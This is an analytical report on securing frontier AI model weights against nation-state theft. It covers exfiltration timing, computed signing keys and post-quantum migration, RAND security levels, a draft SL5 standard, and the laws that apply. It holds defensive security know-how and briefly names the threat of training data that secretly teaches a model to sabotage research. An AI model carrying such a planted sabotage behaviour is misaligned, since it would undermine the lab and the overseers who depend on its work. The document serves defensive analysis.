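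An alarm can prevent the loss only if the lab detects the thief and cuts off access before the copy is complete. Storm-0558 had been reading mail for at least 31 days before the State Department noticed. In that time, a thief held to an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second could move about 2.7 terabytes, more than the whole 2-terabyte file. Over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second, a compressed copy of 125 gigabytes would take only 17 minutes, which leaves an analyst very little time to respond.

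The lab therefore needs limits that slow the thief down and systems that cut off access automatically. Cancelling the account may not be enough, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether it has since been cancelled. A token that lasts an hour may keep working for most of that hour, long enough to move up to 450 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second.

The Board recommends a standard called Shared Signals, which lets an identity provider warn other services that a login has become risky. It also wants providers to link all the tokens that come from one login and show the link in customers' logs. A security system that finds one bad token could then cancel the rest automatically.

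Automatic cut-off is practical only if false alarms are rare. If a platform blocked an account after each of 1,000 false alerts a day, customers would soon demand that it stop. A lab could more easily accept mistakenly blocking access to its weights once every ten days. New inference servers might have to wait to load the weights until someone had checked the alert, but those already running have the weights in memory and could keep answering users. If the alert concerns a running server, the lab can disconnect it and shift its work to the others.

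## What if an attacker can compute a key instead of stealing it?

Hardware and monitoring protect a signing key only from an attacker who has to get it from the provider. Every signing key has a public half, which the provider publishes, and a private half, which stays secret only because working it out from the public half would take too long. An attacker who could do this quickly could calculate the private key on their own computers, even if it had never left a hardware security module (HSM), and would leave no trace in the provider's logs. Microsoft considered this possibility for its stolen 2016 key.

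The idea that an attacker could compute a key instead of stealing it became much less far-fetched in late 2026, when two frontier labs reported that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on.

### From the public key to the private one

Suppose a toy RSA public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. An attacker can compute the private key by first factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2 and 10, and multiplying those gives 20. The private key is the number that, multiplied by the public key's 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 times 7 is 21. With large numbers, only the factoring is hard. Mathematicians have studied it for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers.

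Elliptic curve cryptography, a newer method with shorter keys, relies on a different problem. The key's owner takes a published point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. That number is the private key, and the resulting point is the public key. The owner can compute the public key quickly by repeated doubling, but an attacker who sees only the two points has to search for the number. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

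A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with ones that should be hard for quantum computers too. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

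Factoring records are still rising. In November 2026, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity Monday* that Steve Weis had used Claude and about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old public challenge. By the usual formula for the best published method, this takes about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number that researchers factored in 2020, so it doesn't require a mathematical breakthrough. RSA keys in use today usually have at least 2,048 bits, and factoring a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

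### What a computed key would open

Nanos and colleagues write that RSA signatures protect websites, software and logins, among other things. A cloud platform also uses public-key cryptography for attestations and encrypted connections between its machines.

| What the key protects | Usual method | What someone who computed the private key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens | RSA | Pose as any user of the identity provider |
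| Server certificates | RSA for about 40 percent of new ones, elliptic curves for most others | Pose as the storage service or KMS, if they can also intercept the traffic |
| Signed software | Mostly RSA | Pass off malicious code as a genuine update |
| Attestations | 256-bit curves at Intel, 384-bit curves at AMD and Nvidia | Make an unprotected machine look protected |
| Encrypted connections | Mostly 256-bit curves | Read traffic they recorded earlier |

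For attestations, the most valuable target would be a chip maker's top key, on which the certificates for all its processors depend. Someone who computed Intel's top key could get past a lab's list of approved processors by forging a certificate for one of them.

The weights file itself is safer. A lab normally encrypts it with AES, a symmetric method that encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, so an attacker has no public key to work from. Even a quantum computer would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a 32-byte AES key. In July 2026 Claude found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, but they didn't compromise any system in use, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

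However, the KMS has to send this data key to the machine that needs it, over a connection that commonly relies on public-key methods. A state that copied the encrypted weights and recorded the connection could wait until it can compute the connection's key, then recover the data key and decrypt the weights. NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

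How much this threatens weights depends on how long they stay valuable. SMBlog points out that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. A frontier model is usually out of date within a few years, so a state would gain far less from decrypting today's weights in 2040 than in 2028.

The time and computing power needed to compute each key also matter. Modern connections use a new temporary key every time, so an attacker has to repeat the work for each recorded connection, whereas one signing key opens every account that trusts it. If computing a key took six months on a state's largest computers, the state would probably choose a signing key. But if the provider replaced its signing keys every month and stopped trusting the old ones, the computed key would be useless by the time the calculation finished. Key rotation therefore also protects against slow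 calculation, except where the key is built into hardware and can't be replaced.

### What the labs and governments have disclosed

Two separate discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the lattice problems behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type these standards use. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026). SMBlog describes the requirement more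 vividly, as a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

The second discovery became public on 2 December, when the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

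Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They gave no technical details.

It was not clear at first whether the government meant the lattice results. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified this on 5 December, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies aren't publishing their methods. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither they nor the US government had named the affected standards as of 6 December, or said whether the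 discovery weakens them or breaks them completely.

Anthropic and OpenAI also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They have good reason to, because a state that stole the weights of a model able to find such a weakness could use its copy to look for the same weakness. Stealing weights might therefore be a way to get keys, as well as the reverse.

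### What people have inferred or heard

Most of the speculation concerns 256-bit elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, noticed that the NSA's advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but doesn't single out RSA. He concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

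The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods was approved for national security systems, so the NSA might have written much the same list without a new discovery. Valsorda's other clue is better evidence. Contrary to its earlier advice, the NSA now allows operators to combine ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, apparently because that combination is the most widely available.

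Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him P-256, NIST's most common curve, was broken. He doesn't know the details. Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if no one can use the weakness yet.

Tsai also quotes speculation reported by the mathematician John D. Cook that a new algorithm reduces the security of an elliptic curve key from half its length in bits to a third. A 256-bit key would then take about 2<sup>85</sup> steps to find instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. If 100,000 chips each performed ten billion steps a second, they would need about 1,500 years. A 384-bit key would take 2<sup>128</sup> steps, the number previously expected for a 256-bit key. Such an algorithm would explain both the warning about 256-bit curves and the official calm, but its existence is only a rumour.

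The analyst Marin Ivezic, quoted by Tsai, heard from unnamed sources that the lab involved expected to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack. An attack might also require more than the public key, such as many signatures made with the same private key. That requirement would do little to protect an identity provider, because it issues new signatures all day.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that nobody outside government knows whether the NSA had already found the weakness. The same is true of other states' agencies.

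### How fast to move

After receiving a briefing, Cloudflare head Matthew Prince urged everyone to move at once and assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. NIST (2026) also wants organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and calls the change a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

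Others object to how the government delivered its message. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) finds the urgent headline hard to reconcile with a list of tasks that will take months or years. Operators can't issue new certificates, for example, until they have set up new authorities to sign them. The institute wants organisations to start immediately but not rush to finish, because rushing would cause outages. Soghoian shares this worry, and criticises NIST for declaring confidence in its new standards without saying which old ones are at risk.

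The advice surprised Schneier for a different reason. Cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for much less time than RSA, so AI might find more weaknesses in them. Anthropic's lattice results make this a reasonable concern. But if the labs are right that their undisclosed discovery affects only older methods, staying with those methods isn't safe either.

### Using two methods at once

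In a hybrid scheme, two machines agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix both secrets into the key for their connection. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. A common version of ML-KEM adds only about 2.3 kilobytes of data to each connection.

Hybrid signatures need more care, because the service checking a token has to require both signatures. If it accepts either one, the attacker can forge whichever is weaker. ML-DSA signatures are also at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 256 bytes for a signature made with a 2,048-bit RSA key. A token travels with every request, and many web servers reject request headers longer than about 8 kilobytes, so a token that already lists many permissions might no longer fit.

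Whichever methods a provider chooses, it may have to replace them again. Cryptographic agility, the ability to swap algorithms quickly, depends on knowing where a system uses each one. The provider also has to make its services reject the old algorithm after the change. Otherwise an attacker could compute an old key and use it the way Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key from 2016.

### HSMs and chips that can't change

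Before an HSM can generate a post-quantum key, it needs software for the new algorithm and enough memory to run it. It has to generate a new key because it can't convert an RSA key, and every service that checks signatures then needs the new public key. Organisations that require certified devices have few to choose from, since R Street Institute counts only 16 post-quantum implementations with FIPS 140-3 certification as of September 2026.

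A hardware root of trust is harder to replace. Many processors check the first software they load with a public key fixed during manufacture. Someone who computed the matching private key could sign malicious firmware that the processor would accept. An owner who can't change the built-in key has to replace the chip. If a lab had to replace 100,000 AI chips at $35,000 each, it would cost $3.5 billion. NSA advises buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant roots of trust and firmware signatures because built-in keys are hard to replace.

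Manufacturers can avoid lattices for firmware by using hash-based signatures, which rely only on functions that turn data into short fingerprints. Cryptographers have studied these functions for decades. The versions that the NSA recommends for firmware limit how many signatures each key can make. This limit is acceptable for a few updates a year but not for millions of login tokens.

### The deadlines

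President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026, and press accounts differ on its deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 31 December 2030 for key establishment and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures, both for federal agencies' high-value assets and high-impact systems. Matishak and Martin give the same two years and add that agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, which seems to apply the 2030 deadline to the whole migration. A separate NSA rule requires new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

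These deadlines don't bind a lab's own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating in the first half of 2027, and to migrate their critical systems earlier. But in October, Coker reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2029. Unless those providers speed up, a lab could replace all its own keys and still spend two years relying on a cloud whose login tokens, certificates or firmware use the old methods.

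## How well are the leading labs protected against states?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), the ratings mean both companies can cope with routine attacks but are exposed to advanced espionage by states such as China.

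Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She told a newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

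Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can't verify details such as SL3's limit of 20 people who can copy the full weights. But the lack of access could have made the rating too high as well as too low. A reviewer without access may overlook a defence that works, or may trust an announced defence that has many exceptions.

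### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report supports the main point of the reviews. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently protects against these attackers.

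RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims to protect against, so it isn't claiming to meet all of SL3. On this point, its description of its own security is consistent with the rating it disputes.

The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't promise its defences would hold if a state used its best tools. But states often use simple methods, such as the guessed password that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft, and Anthropic's hardware keys and two-party approval should stop many of those.

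Anthropic expects protecting its models from states to get harder, and gives three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Attackers are improving faster than defences because AI models help them. And its measures against distillation, which make it harder to copy a model's abilities through ordinary accounts, also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

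The same risk report describes a smaller failure. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got hold of an API key through a weakness in software used to collect that data. For about two weeks before Anthropic learned of it, they could use several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Anthropic then responded quickly, containing the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't reach any weights.

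thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Candour of this kind makes labs hard to compare, because a company that lists the attackers it can't stop looks worse than one that says nothing.

### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". The measures the newspaper found at OpenAI mostly concern people and buildings (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Its offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and separate areas for private and public meetings. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board.

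Anthropic, too, has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own employees. In a filing before its shares went on sale in November, it said people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These precautions make sense against spies who bribe engineers or hide microphones, but they are little help in judging how far someone with a stolen cloud credential would get. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A state could do at least as much, though breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights.

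Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its safety framework. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google doesn't say in the framework which level it has reached. xAI's August 2025 framework promises only enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor. Meta's February 2025 framework promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

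Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they mainly need to protect unreleased models, research know-how and whatever else they keep closed. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was among the companies that promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to invest in protecting unreleased weights. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, which suggests it worries about losing people and what they know.

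The ratings reported in December cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies do better or worse. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the best state attackers doesn't settle this either, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems. It sees the same weakness in RAND's reviews.

### How far it is from SL3 to SL5

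SL5 is meant to stop operations with up to 1,000 times the budget and 100 times the staff of those SL3 is meant to stop. A lab therefore can't get from SL3 to SL5 by doing the same things more carefully, and RAND's benchmarks for SL5 include different kinds of measures as well as more of them.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Main additions | Few central copies, approval by several people, software that makes copying hard | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, a delay before code changes take effect | A network with no outside connection for stored weights that aren't in production use |

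The number of layers matters a great deal if they really are independent. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each layer, one attacker in four gets past two layers, one in 16 gets past four, and one in 256 gets past eight.

Most SL3 measures are rules and software that a lab can introduce within months on machines it already rents. SL4 depends on features of the chips, and SL5 requires moving some of the weights out of the ordinary cloud.

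### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND listed what SL5 would need but didn't write a specification that a lab could build from. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun writing one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with about 100 technical specialists from labs, government and data centre companies. They thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but say this doesn't imply endorsement.

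The draft contains 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families such as access control, staff and supply chains. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US government agencies use. For each control, it repeats NIST's general wording and adds what a lab would have to do to meet SL5. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A complete standard would add most of the controls that the US government already requires for secret information.

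The lab would develop, train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and signed could run in an enclave, and researchers couldn't run commands there interactively. A remote attacker who stole a password, or even a signing key, would have no connection over which to use it.

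One of the controls caps how much data can leave an enclave. The cap has to be physical, so that an intruder who controls all the software still can't raise it. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number because it depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants a theft to take. If a lab wanted the theft of a 2-terabyte file to take three years, the cap would be about 21 kilobytes a second. If it assumed the thief would first compress the file to 125 gigabytes, the cap would be only 1.3 kilobytes a second, which six AI agents would use up by writing 50 tokens a second each.

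Such a cap rules out a public chatbot, since OpenAI's models were already writing more than 5,000 times the allowed amount in early 2024. The cap is tight even for internal research. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or letting the model send out only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out. The draft acknowledges that the control works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs.

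Data too large to send under the cap would travel between buildings on encrypted drives. Frontier labs sometimes want to train one model across several sites, which normally have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites exchange updates once a day by courier, but they admit that training across several sites may not be feasible under this rule.

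The draft also limits who may enter the rooms. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level may enter unescorted, always at least two at a time. Everyone else, including a technician replacing a fan, needs an escort from the top level. Staffing one room with two top-level people around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. The lab would rescreen top-level staff every 13 months, using a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and they would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

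A third control requires each encrypted connection between buildings to use at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. The traffic then stays secret even if one company's device has a flaw or a back door. This follows an NSA practice known as the "Rule of Two". It addresses shared weaknesses more directly than a third approver or another firewall would. The draft leaves open whether this is enough to protect a long-distance line against a state.

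### Why a lab would have to start years ahead

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. It doesn't want them to switch now. Six months is enough time to move a model and change the rules, but not to construct a building or design a chip.

The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would have no windows unless safety rules require them, no wireless devices, and double doors that let people through one at a time. Racks that process the weights would need metal shielding, because electronics give off radio signals that someone nearby can pick up. The draft calls for 100 decibels of shielding, which weakens a signal ten-billion-fold, but leaves open whether that much is necessary.

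The draft's requirements for AI chips will take the longest to meet. It calls for chips that block the rest of the server from accessing their memory without relying on the server's main processor, and that resist physical attack. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for this, and the chipmakers' commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks. A lab has to request such features while the chip is still being designed. Labs currently compete for every chip they can get, so it isn't clear how much influence they would have over the design.

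### Doubts about whether SL5 is possible

Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. In 2024, some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder such an attacker.

Networks without an internet connection have been breached before. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into the isolated control systems of an Iranian uranium plant, probably on USB drives, and had damaged about a thousand centrifuges by 2010. Government vetting has failed too. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied the NSA's documents in 2013. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab that collects similar information from its most trusted staff will hold records of their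 debts, relatives and past mistakes that a foreign recruiter would want.

However, most of these cases are weaker evidence about model weights than they seem. Stuxnet's makers had to get a small program in, but they didn't have to bring terabytes out. Snowden's documents were valuable individually, whereas a thief with a tenth of a model's weights has no working model. A physical cap on outgoing data exploits this difference, and older secret networks had much less reason to rely on one. Insiders remain the bigger problem, because two employees working together could carry a storage drive out.

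Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without help from government. They also don't know how to detect all the harmful material that might enter the network in training data, such as text that secretly teaches a model to sabotage research. SL5 is also supposed to protect models from tampering, so a lab could prevent the theft of its weights and still fall short of SL5.

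The draft describes a design and includes no tests of the whole arrangement. RAND's claim that it is possible to build a highly secure data centre today was about running models, with limited connections and fixed software. Training new models requires constant code changes, which are much harder to accommodate in an enclave where every program must be signed.

### Who should pay, and who should insist

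According to Mehta, Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. These measures could slow the development of new models, so labs that are racing each other have a reason to put them off.

A simple example shows why labs may forgo strict security even when that is bad for everyone. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security would slow its work by 20 percent. After a year, the lab would have lost 2.4 months of its lead. A theft could erase up to the full 12 months. Considering only the lead over the foreign rival, the security is worth having if it reduces the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. But the lab would also have fallen 2.4 months behind domestic competitors that didn't adopt it. The lab bears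 the whole delay, while part of the benefit goes to its country and to anyone a stolen model might harm.

This is a standard argument for public money, public rules, or both. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national sprint to secure American AI systems. Nevo argues that the threat comes both from sophisticated states and from weaker attackers whom AI models will make more capable. If that is right, SL5 would eventually protect labs against many more groups than the few states it was designed to stop.

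The government also has resources that labs can't buy. Rosen wants it to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Thiergart and colleagues mention encryption devices that only the government and its contractors may use, and a programme for making chips in trusted factories. Deeper government involvement would also create problems. Many researchers at the leading labs aren't American citizens, and the draft leaves open how to screen them.

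Neuberger would require the labs to do more, which would at least remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival who does less, though not the fear of losing to a foreign one. The Task Force tries to avoid this problem by keeping strict security optional until a lab is close to fully automating AI research. At that point, it argues, a model would earn more from work inside the lab than from serving customers, so the lab would lose less by cutting it off from the internet. The plan's weakness is that a lab would have to recognise that moment six months in advance, and a state that had stolen the previous model would already have much of what it wanted.

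### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires a lab to reach a particular level on RAND's scale.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. A March 2025 draft of the code asked for at least SL3 or an equivalent. In the final version, each company sets its own security goal and names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any others the company expects.

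The code also lists measures to protect unreleased weights. Companies should keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy, encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in secure hardware, and use confidential computing where appropriate. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all of them if they offer such models in Europe, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

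A frontier lab would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect states to attack, especially after telling investors about applicants with false identities. The code might therefore require more than Anthropic's current scope, depending on how strictly the European Commission reads "adequate" and "expected".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. They may leave out details that would endanger their security, but they must follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that openly aims to stop only criminals can comply.

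The two sets of rules differ most in what they require after a theft. Companies that follow the European code should report the theft of a model's weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, a theft counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a state copied a model and used it quietly for research or espionage, the lab might have to tell the AI Office but have no duty under SB 53 to tell California authorities.
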